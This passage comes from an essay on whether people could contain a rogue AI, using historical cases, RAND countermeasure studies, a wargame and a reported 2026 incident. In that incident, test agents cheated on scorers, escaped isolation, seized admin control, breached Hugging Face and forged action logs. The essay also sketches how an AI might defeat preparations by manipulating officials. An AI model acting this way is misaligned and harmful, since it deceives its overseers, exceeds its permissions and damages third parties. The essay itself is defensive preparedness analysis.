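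On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, Menelik had 73,000 to 100,000 men and the Italian general, Oreste Baratieri, had at most 18,000. Baratieri's columns marched through the mountains at night with a poor map and lost touch with each other, so the Ethiopians could attack them separately. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died and nearly 4,000 became prisoners. Menelik was also lucky, because his army was running out of food and would soon have had to disperse if Baratieri had stayed in his camp. The Italian government fell within days, and in October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. The war is a clear example of the unequal stakes that Mack describes.

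Italy could still have raised a much larger army, and it did so forty years later. Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Walwal, on the border with Italian Somaliland, in December 1934, and Italy invaded the following October. It sent several hundred thousand men, with tanks, hundreds of aircraft and mustard gas. Ethiopia had about a dozen aircraft, many of them unfit to fly, and many of its rifles were decades old. It had bought its weapons abroad and had never built an industry to make them. Britain and France, which wanted Italy's help against Germany, refused for months to sell Ethiopia arms and did not cut off Italy's oil. Addis Ababa, the capital, fell on 5 May 1936.

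Ethiopian guerrillas fought on in the countryside and limited Italy's control for five years, but they needed a strong ally to win. In 1941, after Italy joined the Second World War, British forces and Ethiopian fighters drove the Italians out.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. It did not use that time to force its will on the Soviet Union, which had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War.

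The United States had very few bombs for much of the period. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994) lists 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The stockpile later peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). In October 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, declared that 150 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki would be enough to defeat the Soviet Union, according to a PBS chronology. They had less than a tenth of that number, and the total was so secret that some of their own planners assumed there were at least a hundred.

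Delivering the bombs would also have been difficult. At the start of 1948 the air force had six fully qualified crews and 32 working aircraft that could carry the bombs. The bombs were stored in parts, and a trained team needed two days to assemble one. In January 1949 crews made 303 simulated night attacks on an air base near Dayton, Ohio, and missed by about three kilometres on average. Meanwhile, American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun most of Western Europe in 45 days.

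American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes how the defence secretary, James Forrestal, relied on the bomb. The government was spending money on rebuilding Western Europe that it might have spent on its own forces. Forrestal called this "a calculated risk". He thought sea power, American industry and sole possession of the bomb would offset it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, knew better than Forrestal how little the bomb could do at that point.

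### The case for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their reasoning to ideas about air power. On this view, no defence could stop every bomber, so a country that waited for an atomic attack would lose its cities, and the only real protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. In 1947, a board that had studied the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the country redefine aggression so that its forces could strike first. The Joint Chiefs put those paragraphs in brackets when they sent the report to President Harry Truman, because they thought the decision was political. Preventive war also had support outside the military. According to PBS, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, well known as a pacifist, called for it in December 1947.

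The United States faced the commitment problem that Fearon describes. It expected to lose its nuclear lead and could not trust any promise the Soviet Union made about how it would act after catching up. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union blocked the plan.

Preventive war never became policy. According to Gentile, this was because leaders could not agree on what would justify an attack, and because many Americans believed their country should never strike first. Some also doubted that it would work. In the Harmon Report of 1949, a study for the Joint Chiefs, officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. When General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, publicly recommended a preventive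 war in 1950, the head of the air force removed him from his post.

Truman's own feelings mattered a great deal. The historian Wellerstein (2025) describes him as unwilling to order another atomic attack after ordering two. In July 1948, with Soviet forces blockading West Berlin, Forrestal asked him to let the military take possession of the bombs, which a civilian commission held. Truman told the meeting that "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and two days later he refused. That September, however, he accepted a policy under which the president alone would decide whether to use the bomb, and told military leaders he would give the order if necessary.

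Weakness and restraint both kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union. Until 1948 it could hardly have won with the bombs it had. By the end of 1950 it had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five, and in 1955 it had 2,422 to the Soviet Union's 200 or so. It still did not attack, even during the Korean War. Restraint therefore explains more after the American nuclear monopoly ended than during it, and pimpale's view that the United States lacked the will fits the early 1950s better than 1946.

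### The Soviet bomb

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did, which gave them less reason to start a war over their lead. According to the historian Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated about five years in 1946. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

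Groves knew that his organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He was right that shortages of uranium and industry would slow the Soviet bomb project. But Stalin could take resources from a hungry population, seize factories in Central and Eastern Europe and search Central Asia for ore. Uranium also turned out to be fairly plentiful. Soviet physicists had begun work on a bomb during the war, and spies inside the American project sent them detailed information. Groves knew more about the spying than the other forecasters but apparently left it out of his estimates.

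Soviet leaders tried to control what the Americans knew about their progress. In 1947 they hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which might deter an attack. After their test, they kept quiet until they could build more bombs. The Americans had no agents in the country, but they detected the test anyway and announced it within a month. An AI would probably watch people much more closely than the United States could watch the Soviet Union, so people could not count on it making a similar mistake.

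### The historical cases together

The times in this table run from the first clear warning to the event that settled the contest. Several starting points are debatable. For example, one could date Ethiopia's second warning to 1896, since Italy had good reason to want revenge.

| Case | Kind of gap | Warning to decisive blow | Access to the stronger side's tools | Rivals among the strong | Stronger side's aims | Outcome |
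|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mexico** | Steel, horses, ships, immunity to smallpox | About 4 years (1517–1521) | A few captured swords | Rival Spaniards, who joined Cortés | Gold and rule | Conquered |
| **Peru** | Steel, horses, immunity to smallpox | Months (1532) | Captured horses and guns, from 1536 | Spanish civil wars | Gold and rule | Conquered; a small state survived until 1572 |
| **Portuguese ports** | Ships and naval guns | Months at Goa, 2 years at Malacca | Plenty of artillery but no equal fleet | None nearby | Ports and trade | Goa and Malacca lost; Aden held |
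| **Mapuche** | Steel and horses, later rifles and railways | About 330 years (1550–1883) | Horses, which they bred | Little help | Spain: gold and labour; Chile: farmland | Independent until 1883 |
| **Japan** | Steamships, guns, industry | None came | Bought weapons, hired teachers | Several, who sold to Japan | Trade and ports | Caught up |
| **Qing China** | Steamships, guns, industry | 53 years (1842–1895) | Bought and built, but used unevenly | Several | Trade, then territory | Defeated, not conquered |
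| **Ethiopia, 1896** | Industry and army organisation | 9 years (1887–1896) | Bought rifles and artillery | France and Russia helped | A protectorate | Won |
| **Sudan (Omdurman)** | Machine guns, artillery, railway | 2 years (1896–1898) | Captured rifles, poor ammunition | France, but no real help | Rule | Conquered |
| **Ethiopia, 1936** | Aircraft, tanks, gas | 17 months (1934–1936) | Few modern weapons | Britain and France held back until 1940 | Rule | Conquered; freed in 1941 |
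| **Soviet Union** | Atomic bombs | None came | Spies and German specialists | No other nuclear power | Containment | Caught up |

The table shows four clear successes: Japan, Ethiopia in 1896, the Soviet Union and, if we count their long independence, the Mapuche. Each got hold of something important that the stronger side had, and each faced only a small part of the stronger side's strength. Japan, Ethiopia and the Soviet Union also had governments that could direct the whole country's effort, while the Mapuche could act together without one. Rival powers sold weapons to Japan and Ethiopia, but the Soviet Union and the Mapuche managed without much help of that kind.

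### Whether the same conditions could hold against an AI

The difficulty with learning from an AI is that it may improve while people are still learning. Suppose people can always do what the AI could do some time earlier. If that delay is L and the AI's ability doubles every T, the AI stays ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong countries of the nineteenth century doubled their ability every 30 years and Japan was 10 years behind. They would have been about 1.26 (2^(1/3)) times as capable as Japan, which could make up for that with good organisation and some help. If an AI doubled its ability every six months and people were two years behind, it would be 16 (2⁴) times as capable as they were. To be as close as Japan was, people could be no more than two months behind. No single number can measure ability, but the formula shows why a speed of learning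 that was ample in 1870 could be far too slow against a fast-growing AI. The same speed might be enough if the AI's progress slowed, for instance because it ran short of chips.

People could avoid some of this delay by copying the AI. A copied system would be more like the Mapuche's horses than Menelik's rifles, because its new owners could make more copies without the original maker, as long as they had computers to run them on. But the copied AI might keep its old goals instead of working for its new owners as a captured horse would. It would also go out of date if the original kept improving.

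Rivalry among powerful AIs could help people for a while. France and Russia armed Menelik because a strong Ethiopia was useful to them, and an AI might similarly help people against another AI. Such help lasts only as long as the rivalry does. Britain and France left Ethiopia to face Italy nearly alone in 1935 because they wanted something from the Italians. An AI pulling away from its rivals would also soon have less reason to fear them, and so less reason to help people.

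The stronger side's aims are harder to judge when that side is an AI. Japan benefited from enemies who wanted trade, and the Mapuche from enemies who did not think the land worth a long war. An AI might also want something limited, such as computing power and electricity. But the Mapuche lost their independence when a different government wanted the land, and an AI that kept growing might come to want things it had once ignored.

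An AI's restraint would not require people to learn anything, so it does not depend directly on how fast the AI improves. Truman held back partly out of horror at what the bomb did to civilians. An AI might feel no such reluctance unless its developers had managed to give it some. The United States also held back because the bombs might not have won the war and the Soviet army could have taken Western Europe in return. An early AI might also hesitate if an attack was likely to fail or if people could do serious damage in reply, but both reasons would weaken as it improved.

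Chōshū and Satsuma also needed to survive their first defeats. They lost badly but learned what they were facing, and they still had most of their land and people. To learn the same way, people would need an AI's first attack to be similarly limited, such as breaking into a company's computers, and to leave them able to respond. A patient AI would avoid such an attack because it would show people what they were facing.

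### Ten cases chosen by hand

Ten cases are too few for a count to show which conditions mattered most. The conditions also tend to occur together. Countries that had more time usually had more chances to buy weapons, and they often had more time because their enemies wanted less from them. The cases are also not fully independent, since the same empire conquered Mexico and Peru, and Japan defeated China.

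Choosing other cases would change the conclusions. Egypt built factories and a European-style army from the 1810s, but Britain occupied it in 1882. Madagascar's rulers bought rifles and hired foreign instructors, but France conquered the island in 1895. Adding these two cases would make access to the stronger side's tools look less useful. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British and French territory, which fits the idea that rivalry between stronger powers helps the weaker side. These cases are not a random sample from a full list of unequal contests, which would have to include many small societies whose defeat left few records.

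All ten contests were also between groups of people. The gaps were mostly in equipment, organisation and resistance to disease, and it is doubtful that any was a large capability gap. Lautaro learned enough about cavalry in a few years as a groom to defeat the man he had worked for. Japanese officers who trained in Britain could soon command a modern fleet as well as their teachers could. If people could not understand an AI's methods however long they studied them, they could not learn from it in this way and would depend much more on its aims and restraint.

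## Emergency measures after a loss of control

Japan and the Soviet Union took years to catch up with stronger rivals, but a government that had lost control of an AI would want measures it could use within days. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He considered setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue AI.

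He chose these options because each might reach the whole world without long negotiations between countries. He also assumed that the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He assumed it can survive without human maintainers, so a strike by power engineers and repair crews would not stop it.

Vermeer's findings cover only some emergency measures. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a datacentre or separating one network from the rest, and nontechnical attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thinks both are probably essential to any overall plan. He also set aside missile strikes and microwave weapons because they would be hard to use on a global scale.

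### Nuclear explosions in space

Detonating a nuclear weapon high above the Earth would send out an electromagnetic pulse that causes voltage surges in wires and circuits below. The aim would be to wreck the hardware the AI runs on. Vermeer thinks this could work only under four conditions.

An electromagnetic pulse might not do enough damage to stop the AI. Its effect on any one machine depends on the machine's wiring, its protection against static electricity and the building around it. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, and the large datacentres that people would most want to hit may provide similar shielding. Vermeer doubts that anyone could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting off an actual weapon. The pulse might damage power lines more than computers, which would still hurt an AI that needed the grid.

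The United States would also need enough weapons. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 of them, an area the size of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. The number of explosions needed to cover a tenth of that with strong fields would be about

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

There would have to be pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. Nobody knows how long the pauses would need to be, and the AI could use them to protect itself.

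The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover, while people would have lost the electricity, telephones and computers they needed to keep fighting it. Other nuclear powers would also have to hold their fire, although the attack would look to them like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could explain the attack to them beforehand, but that would involve the negotiations it had hoped to avoid by acting alone.

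Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. If each had an even chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four holding would be about 6 per cent. A pulse is also a poor choice if people know where the AI is, because they could cut the power to those places instead. They would need a pulse mainly when they did not know where the AI was, and it would then have to cover far more of the Earth.

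### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to copy itself to new machines and coordinate its existing copies. But a shutdown would be difficult because the internet has few central points to switch off, and routers usually redirect traffic around a failure.

Vermeer looks at three ways to shut down the internet. One is for the largest backbone companies to all withdraw the routes that networks use to direct traffic at once, which would make most of the internet unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, nobody publishes a full list of them, and monitoring systems would probably reverse such a large change automatically. A very capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

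A second target is the domain name system, which turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more tractable approach. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. Vermeer also calls the system "a solution to a human problem", because an AI could store the numerical addresses itself.

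People could also disconnect the internet's cables. There are more than 1,500 sites where networks exchange traffic, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. A small number of sites carry much of the traffic, so disabling them would seriously disrupt the internet. But satellites and the private networks of large companies would remain, and the work would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer thinks disconnecting the whole internet in time would be physically impossible.

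Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. It would still be running on every machine it had reached, and people would have to find and remove it without internet access.

Shutting down the internet would be worth doing only if it slowed the AI more than it slowed people. As an invented example, suppose an AI doubles the number of machines it controls every day, and a shutdown makes each doubling take ten days. The AI would then need 100 days instead of 10 to grow about a thousandfold. If people worked at half their usual speed without the internet, they could do 50 days' worth of normal work in that time, five times as much as they could have done without the shutdown. If they worked at a twentieth of their usual speed, they could do only five days' worth, and the shutdown would have left them worse off.

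A shutdown would probably work best against the least capable AI. Several of Vermeer's doubts concern a system clever enough to find its own routes and addresses, which a weaker one might be unable to do.

### Programs that fight the AI

Vermeer's third option is to use narrow AI programs with little or no independence. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin" and credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer", would search infected machines for the AI and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but calls them highly speculative.

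Either kind of tool would have to be very good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume that people could build such tools, since a rogue AI would presumably already have the same skill. But the defenders might lack that skill. They would need an AI that they trusted and that was nearly as capable as the rogue one.

A hunter/killer would also have to stay under human control, which could make it weaker than a rogue AI with no such restrictions. If people loosened the restrictions to help it win, they might end up with a second rogue AI. An off-switch has a similar drawback, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

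The hunter/killer would have an important advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole datacentres while the rogue AI might have to steal processing time from scattered machines. This advantage would shrink as the rogue AI took over more hardware, so starting early would help.

Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the options by sending in the AI tools first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The tools would have to go first because they would need the internet to spread. He warns that even this combination might not be enough.

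### Vermeer's conclusions

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, and he therefore thinks it is essential to prevent such a crisis. He also concludes that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis, so that they could respond together with local, regional and national measures instead of relying on one country's drastic action.

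This is evidence for the "rarely" version of the claim, but only for part of what people might try, because Vermeer considered only options that were quick, global and possible for one country alone. That ruled out much of what governments would probably try first. He worked mainly from published research and his own judgement about what a clever AI could get around. He did not simulate a conflict, and he calls the analysis preliminary.

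His options are not entirely improvised, either. The pulse would use missiles and warheads that took decades to build, so even if it worked, it would not count against the "only with preparation" version of the claim.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer's analysis assumes that a government already knows it is facing a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the participants did not know this at first. Vermeer co-wrote *Infinite Potential*, so the exercise is not fully independent of his paper.

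The exercise, called Robot Insurgency, ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. They spent two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers.

The scenario began with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks in other countries. Nobody told the participants who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

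All four groups debated who had carried out the first attack, because the right response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, participants saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks before the agents spread. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. An AI might therefore delay the right response just by planting evidence against another country.

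Participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested isolating datacentres that might be compromised, protecting vital infrastructure, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. However, they doubted that the government could shut down such systems on a large scale. They did not know which ones were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies that built and ran them, some of which were foreign. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications people would need to coordinate anything.

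In the second half, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating a single datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

According to Smith and colleagues, many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively if a rogue AI was responsible. They said people would need to develop the necessary capabilities beforehand.

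This opinion is weaker evidence than it may seem, because participants were pessimistic about a situation the organisers had written into the scenario, in which the agents had already spread widely. The exercise also did not test whether any of the proposed responses would have worked. It is more useful for identifying what would slow a government down. Much of that was missing information, such as who had attacked, what would be hit next and which machines to unplug. The scenario was paused for the two hours participants had to discuss these questions.

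### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long some of these steps took in practice. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a server meant for downloading software. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

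According to OpenAI's technical report, agents posted their first message on an improvised message board on 12 May. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using such a board and getting unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the server to communicate and move through the network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

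The server failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they went on to exploit a different weakness in the software.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Agents extracted secret information from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

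Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in its systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and on 20 July the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

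### How late people were

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. The last column of this table shows the delay up to the evening of 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the tests.

| What the agents had done | Date | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Posted the first message on a shared board | 12 May | 68 days |
| Reached the internet through the server | 26 May | 54 days |
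| Gained administrator control of the server | 26 June | 23 days |
| Reached the internet again after the repair | 8 July | Almost 12 days |
| Extracted information from Hugging Face | 11 July | 8½ days |

The longer figures cover agents from different tests, whose activity OpenAI interrupted on 5 July, so they do not describe one continuous campaign. Almost 12 days is probably the fairest estimate of h + r, the time people needed to notice what was happening and respond. At that speed, people would have responded in time to an AI that needed a month to put itself beyond their reach, but too late to one that needed a week.

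Most of that time passed before OpenAI recognised the problem. It began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. However, staff had received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and had seen enough to stop the test then. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led to a quicker response. It also says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realise in early July how significant the agents' communication was. Some people at the company therefore had important evidence before anyone with the authority to act understood it.

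Hugging Face was faster, though it is unclear by how much. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would mean it noticed on the first day, a Saturday. But Hugging Face's disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, says it detected the attack "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes, any day of the week.

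The two companies needed nine days from the start of the attack to work out whose agents were responsible. Participants in the Robot Insurgency scenario were told after a week, which was slightly optimistic by comparison. The companies also had help that a government might lack, because the agents had left credentials where OpenAI could find them and both companies were willing to share information.

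Finding out what the agents were trying to do took even longer. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they seemed more interested in how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it. METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ministers who wanted to negotiate with an AI, or predict its next target, might have to guess at its goals for most of the crisis.

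### What stopped the agents

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing who was behind it. It closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. These were real examples of the measures that participants in Robot Insurgency had looked for, ones that made sense whoever was responsible.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. The minister who proposed asking another company's AI for help might also find the requests blocked, even if that AI was perfectly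 loyal.

Locking the agents out of Hugging Face did not stop them elsewhere. On 19 July, six days later, agents broke out of one part of OpenAI's research environment and gained wider control there. OpenAI staff then stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They also blocked the tests' outgoing internet connections. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known uses of the research model and closely related models. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

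Vermeer's paper had left out local measures like these. They worked largely because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end their runs. If the agents had been able to run themselves on machines in a dozen countries, stopping the tests would not have been enough.

Some of the success may also have been luck. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, but it does not know why. The attack had already lost much of its leadership when Hugging Face cut it off.

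Earlier attempts at containment had left gaps. The repair of 5 and 6 July failed within two days. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator control. Ending an agent's run did not remove the tools it had made, so a less capable agent could use them later.

The kill switch failure on 20 September was a smaller case of the same kind, since engineers again had to step in after a safeguard failed.

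### What these cases can show about a more capable AI

None of these systems had a decisive strategic advantage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very good at breaking into computers, but they depended on hardware their developer controlled and were mostly trying to get a better test score. Unlike an AI preparing a treacherous turn, they had no apparent plan to wait for a better moment. People's success in stopping them is therefore weak evidence that people could stop a much more capable AI trying to escape control.

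The delays are probably stronger evidence. The agents left tens of thousands of messages on OpenAI's own server, and people still took days or weeks to understand what was happening. An AI that was seriously trying to hide would presumably have had more time.

METR found some early signs of AI agents hiding what they had done. At least a fifth of the agents it studied showed clear interest in changing the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained false entries that hid the commands agents had actually run. The examples were small tests, and agents that explained why they wanted to alter records said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the same technique could mislead human investigators, and METR cannot rule out that it missed better forgeries.

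METR's investigators also had to rely on an AI they could not fully trust. There were far too many records to read by hand, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

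However, the delays may exaggerate how slowly people would respond now. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests and, by its own assessment, the monitoring on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. The companies involved have since changed their alerts and procedures, and people who have seen one such incident may recognise the next one sooner.

One of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning and might be the last one people get. This is a personal opinion, and later AI systems may well make careless mistakes too. But the recorded delays leave out any incident that nobody has discovered yet.

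## Preparations made in advance, and whether they would last

Vermeer concluded that governments should plan for a rogue AI before a crisis, and many participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise agreed. But an AI capable enough to defeat any response ministers devised during a crisis might also defeat a plan they had made a year earlier, especially if it had been able to read the plan.

The strongest argument for preparing in advance is that a prepared measure takes no ingenuity to use. People do the thinking while the capability gap is still small, and later they only have to carry out the plan. When Albuquerque attacked Aden in 1513, the defenders did not need to out-think him because they had a high wall. Some defences get hardly any weaker as the attacker gets cleverer. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords of 20 letters. A machine that tried a trillion a second would need about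 300 million years on average to find the right one, and intelligence would not help it guess letters chosen at random.

An AI that can wait before starting a conflict can spend the time looking for ways to defeat people's preparations, including by manipulating the people responsible for them. It might alter a backup generator's controls so that they show a full tank when the tank is empty, or persuade a finance ministry that the generators are not worth funding. Governments also often abandon preparations on their own. California bought mobile hospitals and a large stock of masks and ventilators starting in 2006, cut the money for maintaining them in 2011, and did not have them ready when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

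### Four tests for a lasting option

A lasting option should work without any network the AI might control. An AI could block or forge a minister's emailed order, but it would be much harder for it to stop a technician with written instructions in her desk and a circuit breaker down the corridor. Keeping a machine off the internet helps but is not enough. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection. Someone probably carried it in on a USB stick.

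The option should also need few people to agree. Suppose five officials can vote for a shutdown. In a real emergency, each has a 90 per cent chance of answering and agreeing. In a false alarm, each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing by mistake. If they decide independently, the results depend heavily on how many votes the rules require:

| Votes required | Chance of a shutdown in a real emergency | Chance of a shutdown in a false alarm |
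|---|---|---|
| **One** | 99.999% | 41% |
| **Two** | 99.95% | 8% |
| **Three** | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| **Four** | 92% | 0.05% |
| **Five** | 59% | 0.001% |

A rule that all five officials must agree fails in four out of ten real emergencies, while a rule that two or three must agree does well in both columns. Real officials would not decide independently if they all read the same report, and an AI could forge that report. They would need separate sources of information, for example with one official at the site and another at the power company.

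People also need to be able to use the option on weak evidence, because an AI that hides well may never give them strong evidence. Let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss that acting in time would prevent, after subtracting the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is greater than

C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose L is $10 billion. If shutting down one datacentre costs $50 million, people should do it once the probability reaches 0.5 per cent. If taking a whole country offline costs $20 billion, they should wait until the probability reaches 67 per cent. The measures worth using early are therefore the ones that are cheap and easy to reverse.

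Finally, nobody should be able to remove the option quietly. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of working when new, and each month there is a 2 per cent chance that neglect or sabotage disables it without anyone noticing. After two years, its chance of working is about 55 per cent. If people test it fully every three months and repair any faults, that chance stays at or above about 85 per cent. However, an AI watching a test also learns how the option works, and an AI that knew the test dates could disable it the day after a test.

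### Emergency plans

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies had little to base an emergency plan on. Experts did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Developers did most of the monitoring themselves, with few independent checks, and people could download and modify open models with hardly any oversight. There was no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to an incident.

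The missing threshold seems the most serious of these gaps. Without one, on-call staff have to judge at the time whether they have seen enough to act, as they did at OpenAI in June 2026 when they let the test continue. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write rules for when to raise the alarm and rehearse them. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track who has large amounts of computing power. These steps would help people notice and respond to a problem sooner. But the researchers accept that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so their plan would help least against an AI that gathers resources slowly and unnoticed.

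Parts of such a plan exist. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that loss of control also appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Californian law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Agents broke into Hugging Face and lost their access within three days, so a report on the 15-day schedule could have arrived long after the attack ended.

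CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that the US government's AI Action Plan was still a high-level blueprint that left open who would have the authority to do what. By that assessment, the plan was not yet ready to use.

International bodies could avoid some of the delay of getting governments to agree. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests protocols that an organisation can activate by itself when a crisis affects its work. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and a UN office could write similar rules for AI incidents that cross borders. These protocols would need few people, but they would give each organisation power only over matters it already handles. It is also unsettled who would declare an international AI emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as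 an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as more an institutional problem than a technical one.

All this work is at an early stage. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, found a great deal of research on preventing a loss of control but very little on what to do after one. His framework covers containing and neutralising the AI, as well as making infrastructure and institutions better able to withstand it.

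### Powers to halt large computing sites

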